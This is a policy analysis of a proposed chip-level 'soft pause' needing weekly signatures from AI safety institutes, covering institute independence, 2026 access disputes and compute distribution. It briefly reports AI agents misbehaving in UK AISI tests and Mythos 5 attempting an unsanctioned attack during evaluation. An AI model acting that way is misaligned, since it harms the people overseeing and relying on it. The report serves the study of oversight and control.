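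Under a 3-of-3 rule, only one signer has to meet the condition. Britain and the US could hold two keys and Singapore or the AI Office the third, and the third signer could stop the chips alone by refusing to sign. To know when to refuse, it would need evidence that now goes mostly to others, such as the near-miss reports that American companies may send to the centre and the NSA. A treaty would have to guarantee it the same reports, and the American government would have to agree to share them.

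The signer also has to remain civilian for as long as the chips last. In January 2025 UK AISI could fairly have claimed to be a civilian body, even though it drew on defence specialists. About six weeks later a minister gave it a formal partner in the Ministry of Defence. If the chips had already contained its public key as the non-military signer, the scheme would have lost its civilian safeguard without any change to the hardware. The rules would therefore have to require a new signer when an institute acquires such a partner, and someone other than the institute's own government would have to apply them.

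## Whether an institute could refuse its own government

An institute with no military partner may still answer to a minister who wants the chips to keep running. During a soft pause of a year or two, a hostile government has plenty of time to issue orders, cut the institute's budget or replace its director with someone more compliant.

### Formal controls

The British government controls its institute much as it controls any other part of a ministry. Ministers decide its budget and priorities, and Kyle changed its name and remit with a speech. The staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires them to advise honestly and then carry out what ministers decide. It expressly forbids them to frustrate a decision by not acting on it. A director could show the minister an alarming test result, but if the minister then decided to sign, withholding the signature would breach the Code.

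In July 2025 an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers. The junior minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Lloyd (2025), in another answer titled *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute would still need legislation to compel a company to share a model.

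Parliament also has a weak hold on the institute. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff. It waited almost two months for a reply and was then offered a date when its members would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the director and copied in the minister. The delay is minor, but a director who defied a minister would need support in Parliament, and the institute has no regular way to reach Parliament except through the government.

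No government has yet faced a refusal, so the table infers from each body's legal position how its government would probably end one.

| Body | Quickest way to end a refusal | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The minister overrules the directorate or replaces its head | Publicity, but no statute |
| US centre | The Commerce Secretary issues a directive or replaces the director | Publicity and questions from Congress |
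| Japan's institute | The ministries above it issue an instruction | Up to twelve ministries may want a say |
| South Korea's institute | The science minister designates another body | The AI Basic Act keeps the function alive, so the change would probably be public |
| Singapore's institute | The government withdraws the university's designation | The university is separate from the ministries |
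| European AI Office | The commissioners overrule it | EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government |

The arrangement in the last row offers the strongest protection against a national government. Germany or France could lobby the Commission but couldn't lawfully order it to sign. The AI Office has no such protection against the commissioners, and the law doesn't appear to protect its head, or the head of any of the national institutes, from dismissal.

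### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns became director of the American centre and lost the job within days. The Associated Press describes this as a firing. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. A government can reasonably worry about a tester who comes from a company that it tests. The decision still matters for a signer because the White House made it, even though the centre sits two levels down inside the Commerce Department.

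His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over a week after the Post's story and resigned about three months later. The director of NIST has also been CAISI's acting head since July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The president appoints the director of NIST, so the person who would now hold an American key owes the president his main job.

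If Burns had been withholding a signature when he lost his post, the chips would have missed one weekly authorization, perhaps two, before Fall could restart them. They might have missed none if a deputy had the authority to sign. A government that can replace a director that quickly can shorten a two-year pause to two weeks without tampering with the hardware.

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reports the June order to stop publishing assessments, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. No official has explained the order publicly. Associated Press reports that members of Congress began asking about it in August, and that OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre's own leaders are not on record as objecting to the order.

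The request that staff report informally to a White House office is also unexplained. Associated Press, citing two former officials, doesn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions about the centre. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect people who still work there, which suggests that they expected reprisals. An informal reporting line is also hard for outsiders to detect. Even if a treaty forbade instructions to signers, and other governments read the American statute and the directives, they would still miss instructions given in a weekly phone call.

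The president's Super Intelligence Force is a second centre of decision-making. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its charter allows the government to extend or move its work. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches and hacks. Those reports contain much of what a signer would need to see, and the director of national intelligence will oversee the advice on who gets them.

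None of this proves the centre would give way if it believed a catastrophe was near, because it has never been in that position. It did comply with an instruction to stop publishing, but that required a much smaller compromise of its principles.

### Access by agreement

Britain's institute has had steadier leadership and more money, but in 2026 another country's government interfered with its access to models.

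Both institutes obtain models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Voluntary access can be extensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers live scores from its classifiers, which detect dangerous messages, so that the testers could refine their attacks. It also describes daily contact during critical phases. The AI Security Institute confirms that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A company that shares a model only because the law requires it might offer much less of this help.

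The British institute was in a strong position in the spring of 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the US to which Anthropic gave its Mythos model for safety tests, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also received Fable, a related model, before its release.

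By then Washington had shown how fast it could cut off foreigners' access to American models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by "any foreign national". According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic responded a day later by suspending both models for everyone. On 26 June it said that the government would let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and Lutnick lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it.

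### The withheld model

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, announcing that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access. A week or so later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the American government would review frontier models.

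The British government played it down. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. That was a fair point, since the absence of one model might have been a single company's decision.

On 24 September Politico reported something broader, that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Information reported that the same office wrote the letter declining to release documents on the American testing framework. An unnamed senior American official gave the reason for the request, "Because they're American companies", and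 said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that two days before the Politico story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had dropped the request after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

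Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his example doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing. His wider statement about "the latest generation of models" may well include their models, though.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at release | Anthropic's announcement and a September letter from UK AISI | Confirmed by the company and the institute |
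| The White House asked two companies to wait for a US review | A person familiar with the request, an unnamed American official and an unnamed British official | Well supported, though neither government has confirmed it on the record |
| That request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | LBC's account | Possible, but nobody has published the date of the request |
| Washington dropped the request | The Telegraph | Fits what the minister said the next day |
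| UK AISI is testing current models | Narayan, in a published speech | On the record, with one model named |
| UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1 | Nobody | Unknown |

A Bloomberg report in Business Standard identifies the British official as the one who confirmed Politico's story. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* connects the request to Mythos 5.1, but the order of events doesn't settle whether the two are linked. Politico's story appeared more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released, but the American official described a standing policy, so the request may be older than the story.

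The institute's letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, says only that Anthropic had made the model's American limits clear. The Indian Express points out that ministers have never confirmed any wider loss of access. On 23 October the AI Security Institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack during the institute's tests, but Mythos 5 is the older model. An institute may test a model without publishing the results, so the lack of published tests of Mythos 5.1 doesn't show that the institute lacks access to it.

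Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, from Politico's story to the Telegraph's, a period that included three Fridays. For Mythos 5.1, the gap between its release and the reported reversal was at least 40 days and six Fridays.

### Needing evidence and needing permission

The British institute could still be useful as a signer even though Washington cut off its access to a model in September. Washington could not have made it sign anything. If the chips had contained a British public key, the institute could have refused to sign on any of those Fridays without asking the White House, Anthropic or OpenAI. In this respect a signer is in a much stronger position than a tester, which can do nothing without the model.

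The value of this independence depends on what a signer does when it lacks evidence. If the rule is to sign unless tests reveal danger, whoever controls the models largely controls the signature, because an institute that sees nothing alarming will sign. If testers would recognise four in five dangerous models but saw only half of the new models, they would catch two in five of the dangerous ones. They would catch fewer if companies or governments tended to withhold the models with the most alarming abilities, which seems likely, since Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners even within the US.

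Under the opposite rule, an institute signs only if it has seen enough to think the coming week is safe. If the American government withholds a model, the institute has a reason to refuse, so the government has to weigh keeping the model secret against keeping its own data centres running. This would give the institute a stronger claim to evidence than any voluntary agreement does.

But an institute that applied the second rule strictly in September would have stopped most of the world's industrial AI computing over a single model with restricted access. Hospitals in Kenya would have lost services because of a dispute between London and Washington. Few governments would agree to give the institute a key on those terms, and if they did, such a disproportionate threat would be hard to believe.

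A company auditor who can't check part of the accounts may still sign them, with a published note of what is missing. An institute could likewise sign the week's authorization and state publicly that it had not seen Mythos 5.1. The note would not affect the chips, but other signers and the public would see it. A rule could allow refusal after, say, eight consecutive notes about the same model, which would give the company eight weeks to send the model or persuade its government to let it.

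### Trade, intelligence and the alliance

Even if nobody could forge the institute's signature, the American government could punish Britain for a refusal. In June it withdrew two models from every foreigner with one letter. It could do the same to a country whose institute had stopped American data centres, and add tariffs or limits on chip sales. Losing access to American models would hurt less than usual while most chips are off, because those models would hardly be running. It would hurt more once the pause ended, and British ministers would have to plan for that from the first week.

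When journalists pressed Narayan on whether the restored access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The minister in the Lords said the government has committed £1.6 billion to domestic AI companies and hardware. American companies spend far more than that in a single year, so the dependence will last for a long time.

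Britain has some leverage because the US also has something to lose. In August five Democratic senators told the administration that sudden and unexplained limits on American models would push companies and allied governments towards Chinese ones. Their letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, calls the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". Washington reversed the June ban and, apparently, the September request within weeks. An ally with supporters in Congress and in the companies can get a bad decision reversed, but Britain was relying on a favour, and a year of refusals would require a much larger one.

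Rules on sharing intelligence would constrain the institute less visibly. Its partner agency in GCHQ works closely with the NSA, which now decides which American models count as most dangerous. Intelligence services generally forbid a recipient to publish shared material without the supplier's consent. If the first sign of a runaway system came to London from the NSA, the institute could refuse to sign, but it couldn't tell the world why unless the Americans agreed. If they opposed the refusal, they would have good reason to withhold consent, and the institute would have to defend a worldwide halt with no published evidence.

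Narayan credited Britain's recovery of access to weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, including a gathering that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The institute's scientists regained access to the models because a minister, the prime minister and the King had used their influence on their behalf. A director who relies on the minister's diplomacy for evidence is badly placed to defy the minister later.

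Some analysts think Washington will tolerate the British role only for a limited time. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, called the withheld model "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond two years. In his view, the US increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. A network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and it would be one if those institutes were given a key.

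### Whether an institute has ever contradicted its government

There is no public record of an institute contradicting its own government on an important matter. UK AISI has embarrassed companies, most directly when it disclosed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had misbehaved in its tests, and it also disclosed its own part in that incident. In its September letter, it acknowledged that it did not have Mythos 5.1, at a time when the government preferred to talk about close cooperation. But the letter also described the institute's long-standing arrangements with developers, which matched the government's line.

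The lack of a public quarrel between an institute and its government has innocent explanations. The institutes are young, ministers in London have mostly supported theirs, and disagreements between officials and ministers normally stay private. But foreign governments still have no evidence that an institute would refuse its own, because they can't tell one that has never disagreed with its ministers from one that has disagreed and kept quiet.

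In September 2017 the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, David Norgrove, wrote publicly to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, that he was surprised and disappointed at Johnson's use of a figure for Britain's payments to the EU. Norgrove kept his post for more than four years afterwards. Parliament had created the authority by statute, and it answered to Parliament instead of to a minister. Contradicting a politician about a number is far easier than stopping the chips for a year, but the case shows that legal form can help a public body stay independent of its government.

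The American case is less encouraging. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, although the law gives the commissioner a four-year term.

### What a law could change

A useful law would keep a refusal in force beyond the government's first reaction to it. It would make the institute a separate legal body that owns its key, give the director a fixed term, and let the government dismiss the director only for stated misconduct and with parliament's approval. Disagreement about a signature would not count as misconduct. Under such a law, what took the White House about seven days in April 2026 would take months.

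The law would also have to protect the signer's funding. A pause of one or two years would cross at least one annual budget, and a legislature could cut the funding of a signer that it didn't dare to dismiss. Britain could fund its institute several years ahead. In the US, Congress now funds the centre one year at a time. Representative Jay Obernolte's proposal to make it a permanent unit of NIST would protect its existence but still leave it under the Commerce Secretary.

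Few parliaments would let an official halt the economy with no possibility of appeal. One compromise is the Bank of England Act 1998, which gives the Bank control of interest rates but lets the Treasury override it in extreme economic circumstances, by a formal order that lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. A similar clause could let ministers order the institute to sign for up to four weeks, but only openly and in writing. The other signers would know that the government had ordered that week's British authorization, and a treaty could let them disregard it. This is weaker than full independence, but ministers could no longer reverse a refusal with a private call.

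The same design would be harder to adopt under American constitutional law. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the sole director of an agency with significant executive power. That ruling would almost certainly cover a single official who could switch off the country's data centres. Whatever Congress wrote into its charter, an American institute could therefore promise technical honesty more credibly than it could promise to keep refusing the government.

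No British, Korean or Japanese law could secure American evidence either. A British ban on selling models that UK AISI hasn't tested, which campaigners for mandatory testing want, would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it to anyone in Britain. The EU has the strongest powers over AI companies, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, and still lacked Mythos 5.1. Only an American law or a treaty that Washington had signed could guarantee foreign signers access to a model that stays inside the US. In September, Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

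## Which countries would have no signer

Even if a treaty guaranteed evidence to foreign signers, most countries would still have no signer of their own. Without one, a country with few chips would lose the AI services it rents whenever an institute it cannot influence refused to sign. A country with many chips could respond by keeping them out of the scheme.

### The Network on a map

The Network's ten members represent about 1.2 billion people, or one in seven people worldwide, if the European Commission counts for the whole EU. The US is the only member among the world's ten most populous countries, which also include India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Russia. Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have no members, and South-East Asia has only Singapore. Nine of the ten members are high-income countries by the World Bank's measure or, in the Commission's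 case, a union of them. The exception is Kenya, the only African member.

The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to include non-members by sharing information and tools with them, but did not commit the Network to admitting them. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 list of members has the same ten names as the list from November 2024.

Kenya has about 57 million of Africa's 1.5 billion people, and the Network's rules don't make it a representative of the rest. It has no institute, and there is no sign of a Kenyan team that tests frontier models. With a key, Kenya could refuse as effectively as Britain, since every signature would count equally. But officials in Nairobi would have to rely on other members' findings for each week's decision, so the members that supplied them would have most of the influence. Kenya would have more influence if it also had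 its own testers, and a small team would cost very little compared with the data centres it could stop.

In July 2026 China offered countries outside the Network another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that 29 governments signed the agreement to set it up, including ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. The Network, by contrast, has had one African member for two years. AI Central's newsletter article *China Plants The Flag* lists Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia among WAICO's founders and notes that no major Western democracy joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, put the membership at 38 a month later.

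Unlike the Network, WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters, so on paper it better fits Buterin's phrase "major international bodies". But AI Central describes its members as countries that want access to compute, systems that work in their own languages, and uses in healthcare and farming. A soft pause would take away much of what they hope to gain from AI, so a signer that answered to them would probably be reluctant to withhold its signature.

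Stanciuc also reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Such a letter would embarrass countries like Kenya, which has ties to both.

### The Chinese and Indian counterparts

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Tsinghua University lists eight founding institutions, including itself, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and two research centres tied to the industry ministry. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded from interviews and Chinese documents that the association exists mainly to represent China abroad. They found no separate staff, research team or budget, and its telephone number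 and address were Tsinghua's. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat. Some of its member institutions test models, but the association itself does not.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry backed it. A key held by CnAISDA would therefore have no clear owner, and in practice the Communist Party's leadership would decide how to use it. The association would also have difficulty qualifying as a signer without military ties, because one founding member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, works for the military industry as well.

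CnAISDA's stated aims are closer to Buterin's than the Network's are. A document from the Paris launch proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and called for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Network's mission statement contains neither idea. The Chinese document gives the United Nations the central role and the safety institutes a supporting one, so Beijing might prefer a UN body to any group of institutes as the signer.

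China was missing from the Network's first meeting, as Elmgren and Guest pointed out at the time in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch of CnAISDA as a bid for a seat at the table. The Network has not admitted it, and neither side has announced a formal application or an invitation. Singer and colleagues mention that, outside the Network, UK AISI had approached Chinese organisations and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. American institutions would find working with BAAI harder, because it is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

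India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry. Like the Canadian and French bodies, it divides its work among several existing organisations. Singer and colleagues note that the announcement did not discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control. As with China, there is no public record of India asking to join the Network or being offered a seat. India would be much easier to admit than China because it has good relations with most members. An Indian signer would represent more people than the ten current members combined, but it would do little to stop chips, because few of the world's AI chips are in India.

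### Where the chips are

Computing power is distributed very differently from population. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that in March 2025 the US hosted about 75% of the combined performance of the machines in its dataset and China about 15%. The EU had a seventeenth of the US total. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but Pilz and colleagues checked the national shares against other data and consider them reliable. They are less sure about the trend. China's share appeared to reach about 40% at the start of 2022, but that may be due to gaps in the data.

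Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production figures. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including the other nine members of the Network. Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France in 2025 as marginal.

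A chip may be in one country while its owner and user are in others. For example, an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Leaving out Nigeria or Bangladesh would barely weaken a pause, though it would make the pause harder to justify. Leaving out China could defeat it, because China has 10% of global AI compute, which is as much as the whole world could keep under Buterin's minimum target. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031. It projects that around 11% will be in countries outside the US, China and Europe. Some of those countries, such as Japan and Australia, belong to the Network, but others, such as Malaysia, do not.

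### Who could take the check out of the chip

The US has the most influence over the hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. A single American law could require the component in nearly all new chips, and a later law could reverse that requirement.

Washington might not have to wait for new chips to replace another country's key. If the component kept its list of public keys in firmware, a government that could order Nvidia to sign an update could replace the British or Chinese key in every machine that installed the update. Fixing the keys permanently in the silicon would prevent this, but then nobody could replace a stolen key or pass one to a successor institute. A better design would accept a new key only if the existing signers had approved it, so that the maker's signature alone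 was never enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends requiring several parties to approve the use of any verification tool that can also be used to punish.

According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan has no seat in the Network, but its government could ban TSMC from making industrial AI chips without the component. Washington and Beijing would both put great pressure on Taiwan over any such decision.

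A country that hosts data centres controls their buildings and electricity. If its government openly leaves the scheme, it can expel the inspectors, order every operator to open the machines, and let its engineers work on them for as long as they like. The component might delay the engineers for months, or destroy some chips when the machines are opened, but a determined state could eventually defeat it.

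For this reason, the supplier has the most leverage over chips it has not yet shipped. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Singapore held the civilian key and stopped America's data centres by refusing to sign, licences for chip shipments to Singapore could become harder to get.

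### What Beijing would give up

China has reasons to distrust any foreign chip that needs permission to run. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. Buterin's component would openly be a kill switch, and with the Network's current members, the US or one of its partners would hold every key. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification features built into chips. China also set out a principle against foreign control in a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, quoted by Stanciuc, which said that countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology.

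But China is short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. It also estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. If new American chips carried the component, smuggled ones would too, so a refusal to sign would stop them in China whether or not Beijing had agreed to the scheme.

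If China had its own signer and every signature were required, it could stop American data centres, which together hold about seven times as much compute as China's. In exchange, it would have to accept that a foreign signer could stop its chips. Chinese companies could build an equivalent component into their own hardware and let foreign inspectors examine it, so that China would not have to trust an American design. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that both sides vet monitoring devices placed outside the chips.

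### What Washington would give up

The US would hand over the power to stop almost three quarters of the world's AI compute and gain little that it lacks today. It can already limit other countries' computing power by withholding licences. The main exception is China's domestic chip production, which is small. A president who thinks the country is winning would see little reason to accept a foreign veto.

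President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI is his administration's term for AI. The entire purpose of a weekly signature is to make it possible to stifle AI, so every version of the scheme would face this objection while his policy stands.

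The best argument for American participation is that a president who came to fear AI could order a halt at home without any treaty, but would be afraid to do it alone. Baker and colleagues argue that states might not limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They also note that arms control has sometimes led rivals to cooperate against an extreme shared danger. A scheme that stopped Chinese chips in the same hour would remove much of the president's fear. But because neither side could build it in a week, Washington would have to accept the foreign veto years before it wanted the pause.

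Its export policy also works against that plan. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Every American chip sold to China would carry the component, whereas a ban encourages China to build chips without it. People who want a lasting American lead and people who want a worldwide pause button should therefore disagree about chip sales, even if they are equally worried about China.

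### The diplomacy of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. In a speech on 10 November about the dialogue's purpose, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

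An alert channel between the US and China would supply some of the evidence that signers need, but an institute in London or Singapore would hear of a Chinese incident only if Washington or Beijing passed the warning on. The Network also works on testing, so if the US and China discuss testing bilaterally, the US has less need for the ten-member Network and China has less need to join it.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. For Buterin, who fears military AI most, this is the most relevant agreement between the two governments. It places no limit on computing power, and outsiders have no obvious way to check it. According to Xinhua,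 China's state news agency, Xi also said that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. They did not resolve their dispute over chips. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of it. The G20's members include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union, so it brings together many of the governments that the Network leaves out. In September Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards" and suggested a leading role for UK AISI, according to Business Standard. The G20 works by consensus, so the US could effectively block anything resembling a shared switch. A more modest British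 proposal might succeed, such as inviting India and one or two other members into the Network, which Britain also coordinates.

In October, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. In their announcement, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promised compatible security standards, regular exchanges on frontier models, and possibly staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. This would make both institutes better informed, but it would not help India or Kenya, and other countries cannot inspect what passes through an intelligence channel. Canada's AI minister also met like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that campaigners launched at the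 UN.

### Starting with a coalition's own chips

Supporters of a pause can reply that the scheme could start with a few willing governments, which could require the component in the data centres they control, choose their signers, and let others join later. How much compute such a coalition could pause depends almost entirely on whether it includes the US. The table uses Epoch AI's shares and assumes that every chip in a participating country carries the component.

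| Participants | Share of AI compute they could stop | Share left running |
|---|---|---|
| Every country except the US and China | 18% | 82% |
| The US alone | 72% | 28% |
| The US and China | 82% | 18% |
| Every country except China | 90% | 10% |

These are upper limits, because older chips would lack the component. Stanford HAI reports that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if every new chip carried the component, older chips would make up a tenth of the total after about two years.

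A coalition without the US would mostly stop the services that its own citizens and companies use. The American data centres where OpenAI and Anthropic train their models would carry on, and some customers would rent computing power there. Such a coalition could still be useful. Pilz and colleagues found that governments and universities owned about 15% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset. Governments could fit the component to new public machines without forcing anything on private companies, and this would show whether the clocks, keys and weekly deadlines work in practice. If a later American government wanted a pause, it could use a system that engineers had already tested.

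A coalition that included the US would stop the developers whose agents caused the worst incidents of 2026, and the US could use its control over chip sales to extend the scheme to buyers who never joined. Governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia have few other suppliers, so many would accept chips with foreign keys rather than go without. Over time, though, they would have a reason to buy from Huawei.

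Washington would hesitate to slow its chips because China would be free to continue. The US now has about seven times China's compute. If the coalition slowed its chips by 90% and China did not, China would have about 1.4 times as much as the US. At 99%, it would have almost 14 times as much. In UK AISI's comparison of hacking skills, two Chinese models were only months behind the leading closed models, and a soft pause would last longer than that. Chinese developers might still not close the gap in that time, since their chip supply would be unchanged and they could no longer learn from new American models, but few American presidents would want to rely on that.

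A coalition could reduce the risk by agreeing that its signers would keep refusing only as long as China kept its own data centres halted. China would order the halt itself and would not have to put a foreign key in any chip. Other countries would have to verify the halt. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI computing, including monitoring devices outside the chips, power sensors, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They expect people to find ways round the technical methods until research advances, but think the methods that rely on personnel could give some assurance with little preparation. Checking that a data centre is idle should also be easier than checking what a busy one is computing, because idle chips use much less power.

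Such a halt would last only while both sides wanted it to. The Chinese government could end it by ordering its data centres to resume, and the coalition's signers could respond by signing that Friday.

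## How many signatures to require, and what happens when signers move together

The countries that join have to decide how many signatures a chip needs. Buterin proposed three out of three. The Network has ten members, so its governments could require seven, eight or all ten signatures. None of the members looks like a strong signer alone, but the hope is that a group would do better.

Writers on AI chips have said little about how many signatures to require. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that need a licence renewal from a central authority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions approval by several independent bodies, but only as a possible extension. Cryptographers have studied the question for decades, and operators of blockchains and the internet's address system routinely use rules that require a minimum number of signatures.

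### Independent signers

Let *n* be the number of signers, *k* the number of signatures a chip needs, and *r* the probability that any one signer refuses in a given week. Suppose that the signers decide independently. The chips stop when at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse, and the probability of that is

P(stop) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *r*^*j* × (1 − *r*)^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*,

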